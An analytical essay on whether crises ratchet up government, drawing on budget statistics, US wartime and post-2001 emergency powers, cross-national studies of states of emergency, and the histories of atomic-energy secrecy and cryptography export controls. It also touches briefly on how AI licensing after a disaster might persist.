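A search for sudden shifts in Britain's ratio of government spending to GDP since 1836 found four, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. This partly supports Peacock and Wiseman's theory that such upheavals cause the shifts.

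Durevall and Henrekson compared Britain from 1830 to 2006 with Sweden from 1800 to 2006. They first looked for sharp increases in government spending as a share of GDP that later cuts did not reverse. Both countries had one at the time of the First World War. Britain appears to have had another after the Second World War, but only if one ignores the trend already under way. Sweden's spending share peaked again in the economic crises of 1982 and 1993 and fell after each.

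Durevall and Henrekson also tested a version of the ratchet in which spending rises as a share of GDP in ordinary recessions and politicians fail to cut it back in the recovery. This version is narrower than Higgs's thesis, which concerns emergencies that people regard as grave, so its failure would not refute him. They found no consistent evidence for it. Their strongest result came from Britain after 1948, where unequal responses to good and bad times account for about 70% of the growth in the spending share up to 1984. But the extra growth came from rapid increases in good times, the reverse of the predicted pattern.

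The main rival explanation comes from the German economist Adolph Wagner, who argued in the nineteenth century that government takes a larger share of income as a country gets richer. Durevall and Henrekson found that this held in both countries from about 1860 to 1913 and from 1920 to the 1970s, though only weakly in Sweden before 1914. It did not hold before 1860 or after the 1970s. When they also accounted for the proportion of children and old people, who use schools and pensions, they found a stable relationship from 1920 to 2006. They concluded that neither theory explains the growth of government in general.

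The evidence from Italy is mixed. *Does War Make States?* (Pistoresi, Salsano and Incerpi, 2024) applies Beetsma's method to the Italian budget from 1862 to 1945. Between 1897 and 1922, education spending rose when defence spending rose and did not fall when defence was cut. Transfers responded equally to increases and cuts in defence spending, so they did not ratchet. Education was only 0.8% of GDP in 1913, and the paper notes that a 1911 school reform may have had delayed effects. Total spending rose from 17% of GDP in 1913 to 40% in 1918 and was back at its pre-war level by 1925–26.

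### The Swedish objection

Sweden is also the best-known counterexample to Higgs's theory. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that the country avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world. He added that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that many grew a lot in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade. Bryan Caplan wrote on the free-market economics site Econlib (2014) that the Swedish case had persuaded him to abandon the theory.

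Caplan found that government's share of Swedish national product rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden spent heavily to stay out of the fighting, so in budgetary terms it had been through a crisis. Denmark, which also stayed neutral in the First World War, is one of the five countries where Dudley and Witt found a permanent increase in civilian spending.

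Cowen answered in the comments that the Swedish figures directly contradicted Higgs, because spending had returned to its long-run trend after the war. Caplan thought that the trend had become steeper in the 1930s and that some of the wartime increase had remained. Durevall and Henrekson's longer series partly supports both. Spending did not return to its old level after the First World War, but after the Second it grew so fast through the 1950s and 1960s that any ratchet is impossible to detect. Until the mid-1950s, the British government spent a clearly larger share of GDP than the Swedish government. By 1980 the share was 60% in Sweden and 43% in Britain, although Britain had been through far more war.

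Cowen's objection therefore refutes the claim that a country needs a war to get a big government, but Higgs never claimed that. Sweden's growth still weakens Higgs's argument, because it suggests that government in other rich countries could also have grown quickly without a war. If Sweden could add so much in peacetime, some of what Britain and the United States kept after 1945 would probably have come anyway. It is hard to say how much, because economists don't agree on why governments grow in ordinary times. Tullock concluded in *Government Spending*, the encyclopedia article that Caplan used for his figures, that economists "do not really know why" governments have grown.

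### Higgs's reply, and whether anyone can test it

Higgs objected in a comment on Caplan's post that the discussion had little to do with what he himself had claimed. He had already argued, in a 2008 post on the History News Network, that spending doesn't measure the scope of government, and that the ratchet's most important effects are legacies that "no econometrician can tease out of a statistical time series".

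The Italian figures illustrate his point. In 1925–26, just as spending returned to its pre-war share of GDP, Mussolini's government abolished the right to strike and strengthened the police. Anyone who judged the Italian state by its budget would have missed this change and concluded that the state was back to normal. This is true whether or not the war caused the dictatorship.

But Higgs had reported in *Crisis and Leviathan* that several standard measures of government's size showed the ratchet in the twentieth century. He can't count spending as evidence when it rises and dismiss it when it falls back. And if statistics can't measure the most important effects, someone who believes in the ratchet can dismiss any statistical result that contradicts it.

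The claim about scope can still be tested if the researcher lists the powers a government took in a crisis, and sets a date for checking which ones remain, before looking at the outcome. The test also needs a comparison with similar countries that did not have the crisis, or with powers the government was already acquiring. Higgs's thesis would fail if most of the powers lapsed, or if the comparison countries ended up with the same ones. Scope has no agreed unit, so the result would be less precise than a regression estimate.

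### What budgets would show about AI

Suppose that, after an AI misuse disaster, the United States required a licence to train frontier models (the most capable AI models of the time) and kept the most dangerous research secret. An agency of 2,000 people costing $200,000 each would need $400 million a year, a little over a thousandth of one per cent of GDP in an economy of about $30 trillion. The post-war rise in transfers that Beetsma's group estimated was about 3,000 times as large, and economists still argue over how to measure it. Most of the burden of licensing and secrecy would fall on developers who could not start a project and scientists who could not publish a result, and the federal accounts would not include those losses.

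Spending tests are more relevant to an expensive response, such as government laboratories, state-owned data centres or a large military AI programme. They give little reason to expect a lasting jump in the size of the state. The clearest ratchets followed world wars and the Depression, and the gain in transfers depended on a tax system that the Second World War had greatly enlarged. A disaster that killed dozens of people or did billions of dollars of damage would be horrifying, but it would be a tiny shock to the budget by comparison.

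Licensing and secrecy rules for AI need almost no new revenue, so they could outlast a disaster without the bargain over taxes that kept transfers high after 1945. But they would lack the support of millions of pensioners and veterans, who had a direct interest in keeping those payments. Their survival would depend on a much smaller group of officials, legislators and licensed firms. The evidence that they had lasted would be in statutes, refused licences and research that was still secret.

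## Which emergency powers were kept and which were given up

Historians can learn little about individual powers from budgets, but they can trace a power through statutes, court rulings and the opening and closing of agencies. The table follows ten powers that American governments used in four crises. "Ten years later" means 1928 and 1955 for the world wars, counting from the end of the fighting, and 2011 for the attacks of September 11, 2001. The COVID-19 row shows what has happened so far.

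| Power | At its peak | Ten years later | Who wanted it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the railways (First World War) | Government operated nearly all main lines, 1918–20 | Private operation, with stronger federal regulation | Railway unions; William McAdoo, the director general |
| War Industries Board (First World War) | Decided who got scarce materials first and negotiated prices | Nothing | Some of its officials; some steel producers |
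| Prosecuting dissent (First World War) | About 2,000 prosecutions | No Sedition Act; Espionage Act still in force | Justice Department |
| Price controls (Second World War) | Ceilings on most consumer prices | Nothing | Price-control officials, trade unions, consumer groups |
| Rationing (Second World War) | Petrol, tyres, sugar, meat, shoes and other goods | Nothing | Hardly anyone |
| Income tax withholding (Second World War) | Employers took tax out of most wages from July 1943 | In force | Treasury; most of Congress |
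| Internment (Second World War) | About 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps | Nobody in camps; a law allowing detention in a future emergency | Some West Coast growers and politicians |
| New York rent control (Second World War) | Federal rent freeze from November 1943 | In force, under state law | Tenants |
| Detention without trial (September 2001) | Nearly 700 men at Guantánamo Bay in 2003 | 171 men | Military; most of Congress |
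| Stay-at-home orders (COVID-19) | Most states, spring 2020 | No orders so far since 2021; many states have limited the power | Some health officials |

By the end of the decade, the government had stopped using six of the eight powers from the world wars. Only withholding and New York's rent control still worked much as they had in wartime. But railway operation, the prosecutions and internment had each left some effect on the law, and price controls and industrial planning both returned for a while within fifteen years. Only rationing left almost nothing behind. This broadly agrees with Higgs, who expects government power to shrink a great deal after a crisis, but not to its earlier level. These are famous cases, though, and a random sample of wartime regulations might look different.

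### The First World War

Congress planned from the start for the railway takeover to end, promising in the Federal Control Act of March 1918 to hand the lines back within 21 months of the peace treaty. McAdoo asked for five more years, and the unions wanted the government to buy the lines and share control with workers and managers. The owners wanted their property back, and firms that shipped goods by rail were tired of high charges and poor service.

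Congress returned the railways in March 1920. The same law strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator since 1887, which could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, refuse permission to build or abandon a line, and control the companies' issues of shares and bonds. The Labor Board that the law created lasted only until 1926. So in 1928 the government ran no trains but had more control over the companies than it had before the war. Some of that gain would probably have come anyway, because Congress had already strengthened the commission in 1906 and 1910.

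The War Industries Board had few legal powers and relied on the president's authority and industry's cooperation. President Wilson closed it within two months of the armistice. Some of its officials tried to continue its work in 1919 through a new Industrial Board, which agreed prices with steel producers, but the government's Railroad Administration refused to pay them and the scheme collapsed.

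By 1928, none of the War Industries Board's powers remained. Five years later, Hugh Johnson, who had represented the army on the board, took charge of the National Recovery Administration, which used a similar partnership with industry to set wages and prices until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. A study that stopped ten years after the war would miss this revival, while a longer one would include it but have difficulty separating the war's influence from the Depression's.

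The prosecutions for dissent rested on the Espionage Act of 1917 and the harsher Sedition Act of 1918, which amended it. In 1920 Congress refused to pass the peacetime sedition law that the Justice Department wanted, and by the following spring it had repealed the 1918 amendments as well. By the end of 1923 Presidents Harding and Coolidge had released the remaining federal prisoners convicted under these laws. But the Espionage Act stayed on the books between the wars without anyone having to defend it, which left it available for new uses. Prosecutors now use it mainly against spies and officials who leak secret documents.

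### The Second World War

Price controls had far more supporters than most wartime measures. Polls in early 1946 showed that most Americans wanted to keep them. The unions and the Office of Price Administration, the agency that ran them, also wanted them to continue, while manufacturers and farmers campaigned against them. President Truman vetoed an extension he thought too weak, the legal authority lapsed at the end of June, and prices jumped. Congress restored a weaker version in July. Ranchers then kept their cattle off the market, meat disappeared from the shops, and Truman ended the meat controls in October and most of the rest in November.

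Wage and price controls returned in January 1951, during the Korean War, and President Eisenhower ended them in 1953. Higgs would expect Congress to grant them more readily the second time, and it did so within months of the war's start, but it was also willing to give them up again.

The US government stopped rationing petrol the day after Japan's surrender in August 1945, and stopped rationing sugar, the last rationed food, in 1947. Britain kept rationing until 1954. It even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the war, because it was short of food and of the dollars to buy more. Since these shortages continued after the war, this isn't a clear case of a government keeping an emergency power longer than it needed to. Rationing ended when supplies recovered, after the Conservatives had campaigned against it.

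Income tax withholding is the clearest example of a wartime power that was kept. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, and the Treasury could not easily collect a yearly lump sum from so many people. Under the Current Tax Payment Act of 1943, employers deducted the tax from each paycheck. The original income tax of 1913 had also included a form of withholding, which Congress soon abandoned, but this time nobody with much influence wanted to abandon it. Milton Friedman, who helped design the system as a young Treasury economist and became a leading critic of big government, later wished there were a way to abolish it.

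But withholding would probably have come without the war. Sweden stayed neutral and introduced it in 1947, four years after the United States, while France fought in both world wars and did not adopt it until 2019. A mass income tax seems to create a strong reason for withholding, and war is neither necessary nor sufficient. Still, the war helped create the American mass income tax. If the country would otherwise have kept taxing only a few million people, withholding counts as part of the ratchet. If a mass tax was coming by the 1950s anyway, the war brought withholding forward by about a decade.

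The government began to give up internment before the war ended. In December 1944 the army lifted the order that kept Japanese Americans off the West Coast, one day before the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not go on holding citizens whose loyalty it accepted. Most of the camps were still open when Japan surrendered, and the last one closed in 1946. On the day of its 1944 ruling, the Court also upheld the exclusion order, in *Korematsu*, and it did not disown that precedent until 2018. In 1950 Congress passed a law that allowed the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in a future emergency. With that law and the *Korematsu* precedent, the government had more explicit legal authority to put people in camps in 1955 than in 1940, although nobody was in one. No president used the law, and Congress repealed it in 1971.

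Higgs cites New York's rent control as an example of how wartime powers became lodged in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. The federal government froze rents in the city in 1943 as part of its price controls. The state took over rent control in 1950, and about a million apartments are still regulated under a later system that grew out of it. The law now treats any vacancy rate below 5% as a housing emergency, and the city council has to find every three years that the emergency continues for the regulation to stay in force.

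But the wartime freeze covered many other American cities, and most of them had dropped rent control by the mid-1950s. New York had also controlled rents after the First World War, and let those laws lapse in 1929. The crisis introduced the power in all these cities, but local conditions decided whether it stayed. New York had an unusually large share of tenants among its voters and a housing shortage that continued after the war. Many economists think rent control discourages building, which would prolong the shortage used to justify it.

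### After 2001 and 2020

President Obama ordered the CIA's secret prisons closed in 2009, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. The number of men held at Guantánamo fell from nearly 700 in 2003 to 15 at the start of 2025. That drop overstates how much power was given up, because the government still had the legal authority to detain them under the 2001 resolution on the use of force. It also still had the Department of Homeland Security and about 50,000 federal airport screeners.

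The United States ended its national emergency over COVID-19 in April 2023 and its public health emergency a month later. Legal protection for makers of vaccines and tests continued, and in December 2024 the health department extended it to the end of 2029. Early in the pandemic, a post on Econlib (2020) predicted lasting growth in government, but noted that governments were also lifting rules, which the writer thought had happened in none of the earlier crises. The Second World War was a partial exception, since the government put off antitrust cases that might have slowed production. Some of the rules lifted during the pandemic have stayed lifted. For example, Congress has repeatedly extended Medicare's wider payment for remote consultations, which began as an emergency measure. By September 2021, at least 26 states had also passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, leaving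 officials there with less authority than they had in 2019.

### Emergencies across many countries

Ten powers in one country can't show how common ratchets are. Economists and political scientists have also looked for ratchets in states of emergency, which are formal declarations that give the executive extra powers and often let it suspend rights. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), and 99 were under one at the same time in early May 2020.

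Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, a chapter of that book, come closest to testing the ratchet worldwide. They measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties after about 850 emergencies. A fair share returned very quickly, others took much longer, and some may never have returned in practice. Countries whose constitutions give the executive more power during an emergency returned more slowly.

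*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024) provides the index of emergency powers that makes it possible to compare constitutions in this way. It scores six provisions between 0 and 1. Three measure how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, whose approval they need, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other three cover the powers the executive may gain, which are to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to censor the press or seize property. These powers affect how quickly a country returns to normal rule, because a government that gained little from the emergency gives up little by ending it.

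The result is evidence against the popular claim that governments never give emergency powers back. As a test of Higgs's thesis, it has the usual weakness of a before-and-after comparison, which is that it ignores any existing trend. If a country was becoming freer before it declared an emergency, and returned to its old score five years later, it would count as fully recovered even though it had lost five years of improvement.

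General scores for civil liberties can also miss a single surviving power. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, points out that the government first imposed it for 12 days. Parliament extended it until November 2017, when a new counter-terrorism law made versions of several of its powers permanent, including powers to close places of worship and to restrict suspects to an area without a criminal charge. The essay describes temporariness as having come to work "more as a promise than a constraint". A count of emergencies would record only that France's had ended.

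Some governments ignore the limits. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 declarations (13%) unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded the powers it gave them, or kept it going beyond the maximum term. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules. Surprisingly, so were countries that require a second chamber of parliament to approve the declaration, perhaps because a stricter procedure gives a government more rules to break.

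Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied how states of emergency affect democracy itself. They combined records of declared emergencies in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings include 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for economic development, inequality and other influences, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In the 2020 version, *Autocratization by Decree*, the figure is 75%. Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on how they did the analysis.

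A 75% increase in risk can sound more alarming than it is. Sixty democracies over 43 years give at most 2,580 country-years, and 54 cases of erosion among them come to roughly 2% a year. If a democracy's risk is 2% in an ordinary year, the increase raises it to 3.5%, so the democracy would still very probably avoid erosion in any given year of an emergency. The danger lies mostly in long emergencies, since the chance of erosion over ten continuous years of emergency would be about 30%, compared with 18% over ten years without one.

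In their summary for general readers, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), Lührmann and Rooney add that 86% of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency went on to collapse. It would be useful to compare this with the share that collapsed after declining in normal times. Lührmann and Rooney also explain that the powers might outlast the leader who took them, because his successors have little incentive to return to the old rules while they are still securing their own position.

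### Do declining democracies declare more emergencies?

Lührmann and Rooney's first title compared an emergency to a fever, which is both a symptom and a danger. A president who intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of the plan, in which case the emergency is partly a sign that the democracy was already in decline. Hungary's rapid decline began in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party won power, but his government did not declare its first long-running state of crisis, over migration, until 2015.

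Another factor, such as an economic crisis, may cause both emergency declarations and democratic decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil when the economy is in crisis. A slump can also help an authoritarian party into office. Emergencies and democratic decline would then occur together even if the emergency powers did no harm. The experts who rate democracies also usually know when a government has declared an emergency, and may give the country a lower rating partly for that reason.

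Natural disasters help separate the effects of emergency powers from those of the conflicts or motives behind them, because a government can't cause an earthquake to gain power. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* compares types of emergency in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, while those declared over natural disasters were not. If emergency powers alone caused the decline, one would expect some decline after natural disasters too. This suggests that much of the link comes from the conflict behind the emergency or the motives of the leader who declares it.

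Evidence from floods doesn't settle whether emergency powers lead to abuse. An emergency after a flood is usually short and confined to one region, and it gives the government few reasons to arrest its critics. The powers might do harm only when the government has opponents to use them against. That harm would still be an effect of the powers, and it would matter in an AI misuse disaster, which would be man-made and have suspects. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

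Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that declared emergencies generally led to substantially more repression. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks. It is unclear why. Repression may provoke terrorists, or governments may declare emergencies when they have good reason to expect more violence.

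The best evidence that emergency powers themselves do harm is probably that countries return to normal more slowly when their constitutions give the executive more of them. Constitutions usually predate the crisis, so a leader's plans during it can't usually explain which powers are available. But countries with generous provisions may differ in other ways, such as a tradition of strong presidents. In Turkey, emergency powers also seem to have worsened an existing decline after the failed coup of July 2016. Press freedom and the courts had been under pressure for years, but President Erdoğan then gained the right to issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Voters approved a stronger presidency in a referendum held under the emergency. When the emergency ended in 2018, parliament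 extended several of its powers for another three years.

Emergencies probably contribute to democratic decline, and democracies in decline probably declare more emergencies. No study has measured how much of the association each effect explains. If the second explained half of the 75% increase, emergencies would raise the annual risk in the earlier example from 2% to 2.75%, instead of 3.5%.

All of these figures leave out emergencies that governments never declare. A comparison of five countries by the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, describes India under Narendra Modi as drifting towards rule by executive decree without declaring a national emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt likewise concluded that governments used ordinary executive decrees as a substitute for states of emergency during the pandemic.

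### What the surviving powers have in common

Emergency powers plausibly lapse, as a general rule, when the crisis has a clear end and the powers burden organised interests. They plausibly survive when they take few resources to maintain, are secret or are held by a permanent agency. Each part of this generalisation fits some of the cases.

Governments seem more likely to give up emergency powers when the emergency has a clear end. Congress could tie the return of the railways to a peace treaty, and there was no point in rationing petrol once the war was won. The fight against terrorism has no clear end, and New York's housing shortage never ended. Organised opposition also helped, since ranchers and manufacturers brought down price controls that most voters wanted. It did less to end rent control in New York, where landlords were organised too but tenants far outnumbered them at the polls.

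Secrecy can protect a power for a long time, but the power might end quickly once it is exposed. The bulk collection of phone records ran for more than a decade without public debate, and Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The CIA's prisons had a similar history. The Espionage Act, the main law for punishing people who expose such programmes, is itself a power kept from 1917.

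The pattern is most regular for agencies. The Railroad Administration, the War Industries Board, the Office of Price Administration and the War Relocation Authority, which ran the internment camps, were all temporary bodies, and all closed. The powers that passed to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the tax authorities and the Justice Department lasted. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, gives a related reason to watch agencies. It tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy more by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics than through emergency powers.

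But legislators choose where to put a power. If they mean it to be temporary, they are likely to give it to a temporary body, so the body's closure is better evidence of their intentions than of the strength of bureaucracies. The same problem affects Tushnet's suggestion that officials use crises to enact what they already wanted. Withholding, which the government had tried before, survived, while rationing and the camps were improvised and disappeared. But withholding was also cheap and run by a permanent agency, so we can't tell from this case which of these three features mattered.

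How much daily work a power requires of the state may matter more than any of these differences. Rationing needed coupon books and local boards in every county, and internment needed guards and kitchens. By contrast, employers collect withheld tax, telephone companies handed over the phone records, and tenants report landlords who overcharge. Powers that private parties carry out need few officials and soon become routine for everyone involved. I am not very confident in this explanation, because with ten cases and half a dozen possible explanations, at least one is bound to fit.

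Airport screening doesn't fit this pattern, because it is expensive and visible, it irritates millions of voters, and the government does the work itself. It survives partly because the threat that justified it has not clearly gone away, and partly because no politician wants to be the one who relaxed it before the next attack.

Internment is an exception in the other direction. It should have been easy to keep, because its costs fell on a small minority that most politicians could safely ignore, but the government gave it up. Some West Coast growers, who had competed with Japanese American farmers, wanted them kept away for good. But the camps were a burden to run, the military case for them had weakened long before 1944, and employers elsewhere were short of workers. Dillon Myer, the director of the War Relocation Authority, pressed for the people in his camps to leave. Higgs's account,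 in which agencies look for new work to keep themselves alive, would not have predicted this.

After COVID-19, legislatures in more than half of U.S. states cut back public health powers, even though these powers were easy to keep in law and were held by permanent agencies, which should have helped them survive. India also cut back emergency powers after its emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents, censored the press and amended the constitution to limit the courts' power to review its acts. Voters removed her in 1977. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that the limit on judicial review was later reversed. A 1978 amendment restricted national emergencies to war, external aggression or armed rebellion, removing "internal disturbance" as a ground. In both countries, the emergency measures had burdened a large share of voters at once.

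## State control of atomic energy and cryptography

Technologies that a state has securitized are a closer parallel for AI than wartime controls on railways and prices. Officials securitize a technology by treating it as a security threat, so that exceptional measures and secrecy become acceptable. The US government securitized atomic energy in the 1940s, and during the Cold War it regulated the export of cryptography as if it were a weapon. Companies later wanted to sell both technologies to the public. The government eventually gave up most of its control over commercial encryption. It also gave up its ownership of reactors and nuclear fuel, but kept its power to license them and to keep information secret.

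State control of atomic energy grew out of a wartime weapons project, and state control of cryptography grew out of military communications. Because neither began with a civilian disaster, these histories are evidence about how long control lasts once a government has it, but they offer little evidence about whether a disaster would lead to it.

### Atomic energy after 1945

Scientists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, was urging colleagues not to publish work that could help Germany build a bomb. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a government committee showed no interest in controls, so in June 1940 the scientists set up their own system for reviewing papers. One paper they withheld reported that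 graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, and they never obtained enough of the heavy water they tried to use instead.

Secrecy also had a drawback. From late 1940 the project told its scientists only what they needed for their own tasks. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without this rule the United States would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe.

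The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Army's project to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission became the sole owner of all plants for producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also took ownership of the material itself, with compensation for any private owners, and nobody could possess the material without its permission. Even transfers of mined uranium ore required a licence, unless the quantity was trivial.

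The rules on information went further. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technology, but legislators struggled to separate the two. In early 1946 they also learned that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic secrets in the United States and Canada. The final Act created "Restricted Data", which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

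Restricted Data is "born classified". An official has to decide to classify an ordinary government secret, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. A private scientist without a security clearance could in principle make a discovery and then have no right to possess the notes. According to Quist, Congress has never imposed comparable controls on any other subject.

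Over the next two decades Congress relaxed the rules on reactors and fuel much more than the rules on information:

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | No private commercial reactors | Private firms may own them, with a licence | Licence still required |
| Reactor fuel | Government property | Government property, lent to firms | Private ownership allowed at once, and compulsory for power reactors after June 1973 |
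| Weapons and fuel-production data | Secret from creation | Secret from creation, with easier declassification and access for firms | No change |

### Why ownership receded

The United States had little immediate need for nuclear electricity when Congress ended the monopoly in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the US nuclear regulator, argue that Congress acted mostly to keep the country ahead of its rivals. Britain was making progress with civilian reactors, and officials feared that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States as well. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race to develop nuclear power. The Cold War had also been the main reason for creating the monopoly in 1946.

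President Eisenhower also recognised that the monopoly would not last. He called American nuclear knowledge a "wasting asset" because other countries would acquire it by their own efforts. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history for the Department of Energy, describes how he sought political and commercial benefits from sharing this knowledge while the country still had a lead. Companies also pressed for change, complaining at congressional hearings in 1953 that they could not develop nuclear power while the law kept the technical data from them.

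Democrats feared that the change would give private companies a technology that the public had paid for, and the bill passed only after one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. Companies were then cautious, because reactors were expensive and nobody could rule out an accident. By August 1955 only five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans to build one. The commission encouraged companies with research subsidies and, for seven years, the free use of government fuel.

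The commission itself proposed giving up ownership of the fuel in a bill it sent to Congress in March 1963, and industry representatives testified in favour. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) explains that the government would otherwise have had $3 billion or $4 billion tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. The material was also less scarce than it had been. In the same year the government decided to close four of its 14 plutonium reactors, after reviewing how much material it needed for weapons and peaceful uses.

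Higgs's account of bureaucracies would not lead us to expect an agency to ask for an end to its own monopoly, but the commission was giving up an expense and keeping its authority. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the necessary control would continue. Congress deleted its earlier finding that government title to the material was essential to national defence, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile, a website about customs law. But it also declared, in the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), that nothing in the new law reduced the government's power to regulate the material. Companies still needed licences and depended on the government's plants to enrich their uranium.

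Not all the licensing that remained should count as a ratchet. Reactors can spread radiation over a wide area, and countries that never had a bomb project license them too. The American government would almost certainly have licensed them by the 1960s even without the Second World War, assuming that someone had built reactors by then. The war may have brought licensing forward, and it certainly shaped the agency in charge, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Walker and Wellock think that this combination damaged public confidence in the commission's safety work.

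### Why secrecy did not

Much nuclear information did become public. Under the 1946 Act the commission could declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. In 1954 Congress changed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", which left more room for judgment, and told the commission to review its secrets continuously. Large releases followed between 1955 and 1978. But the government's legal power over nuclear information hardly changed. The 1954 Act's definition of Restricted Data is very close to the original and still applies to private work. The Act also made communicating, receiving and disclosing such data separate offences.

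The secrecy may have survived partly because the companies with the strongest interest in ending it no longer needed to. In April 1955 the commission began issuing access permits, which let firms see Restricted Data relevant to the civilian uses of atomic energy. It also introduced a lower grade of security clearance for staff who needed only the less sensitive material. Industry therefore got the data it had asked for without the commission publishing it. People without permits, such as journalists and independent scientists, had much less influence in Congress. A firm with a permit might even benefit from a rule that kept possible competitors out, though I know of no evidence that companies lobbied for secrecy on those grounds.

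The government seldom had to go to court to enforce the rule. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they did.

The exception came in 1979, when a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government may keep private citizens' own nuclear ideas secret, and a rule that nobody tests can last a long time even if its legal basis is weak.

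Secrecy even expanded in some respects. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, officials concluded that some declassified material had helped other countries work towards nuclear weapons more than expected. The law gave them no way to restrict it again, so in 1981 Congress allowed the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets, to restrict certain unclassified information, including some weapons information it had already declassified. Two years later Congress limited this power to defence programmes.

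In 1998 the department adopted rules that presumed information in 14 subject areas was unclassified and required the secretary or deputy secretary personally to approve any classification of privately created data. But the rules also let the department classify new information in a field it had opened. In June 2001, 55 years after the original Act and a decade after the Cold War, the department first used these rules to classify private data, which concerned a way of enriching uranium with lasers.

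A well-informed legislature would adopt some of this secrecy afresh. Nuclear weapons were as destructive after 1945 as during the war, and India's test was new evidence that published information could spread them. Quist reports that six major reviews of the government's nuclear information rules between 1988 and the early 2000s essentially agreed that even some unclassified information needed protection. I think a rule against publishing bomb designs is mostly a correction in this sense. The case is weaker for a rule that makes any private idea in the field secret until the government releases it, because Congress adopted that rule when it could not work out how to separate the dangerous ideas from the harmless ones, and has never returned to the question.

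### Cryptography on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments were its main users for a long time, and the United States put it on the Munitions List, which covers military goods that need a State Department licence to export. The US government wanted to keep foreign governments and criminals from buying codes that American intelligence could not break. Americans could still use any encryption at home.

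In 1976 two academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Banks and software companies gradually adopted such methods, and the internet made them essential to ordinary commerce. By the early 1990s the US government generally allowed the export of mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

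A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers 2^16 × 8 days, or roughly 1,400 years. The 40-bit export limit therefore determined whether a foreign customer's messages were secure or could be read by anyone with a modest laboratory. American companies complained that the limit cost them sales abroad, and many sold the weak version at home too because a single product was easier to maintain.

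The Clinton administration tried to get round the problem in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but left copies of the keys with government agencies. Hardly anyone bought it. Later proposals, known as key recovery, would have left the keys with approved private companies, where the police could get them.

In November 1996 the president moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of controlled civilian goods. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) justifies the move by citing the spread of encryption in civilian life and the importance of the market to the American economy. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

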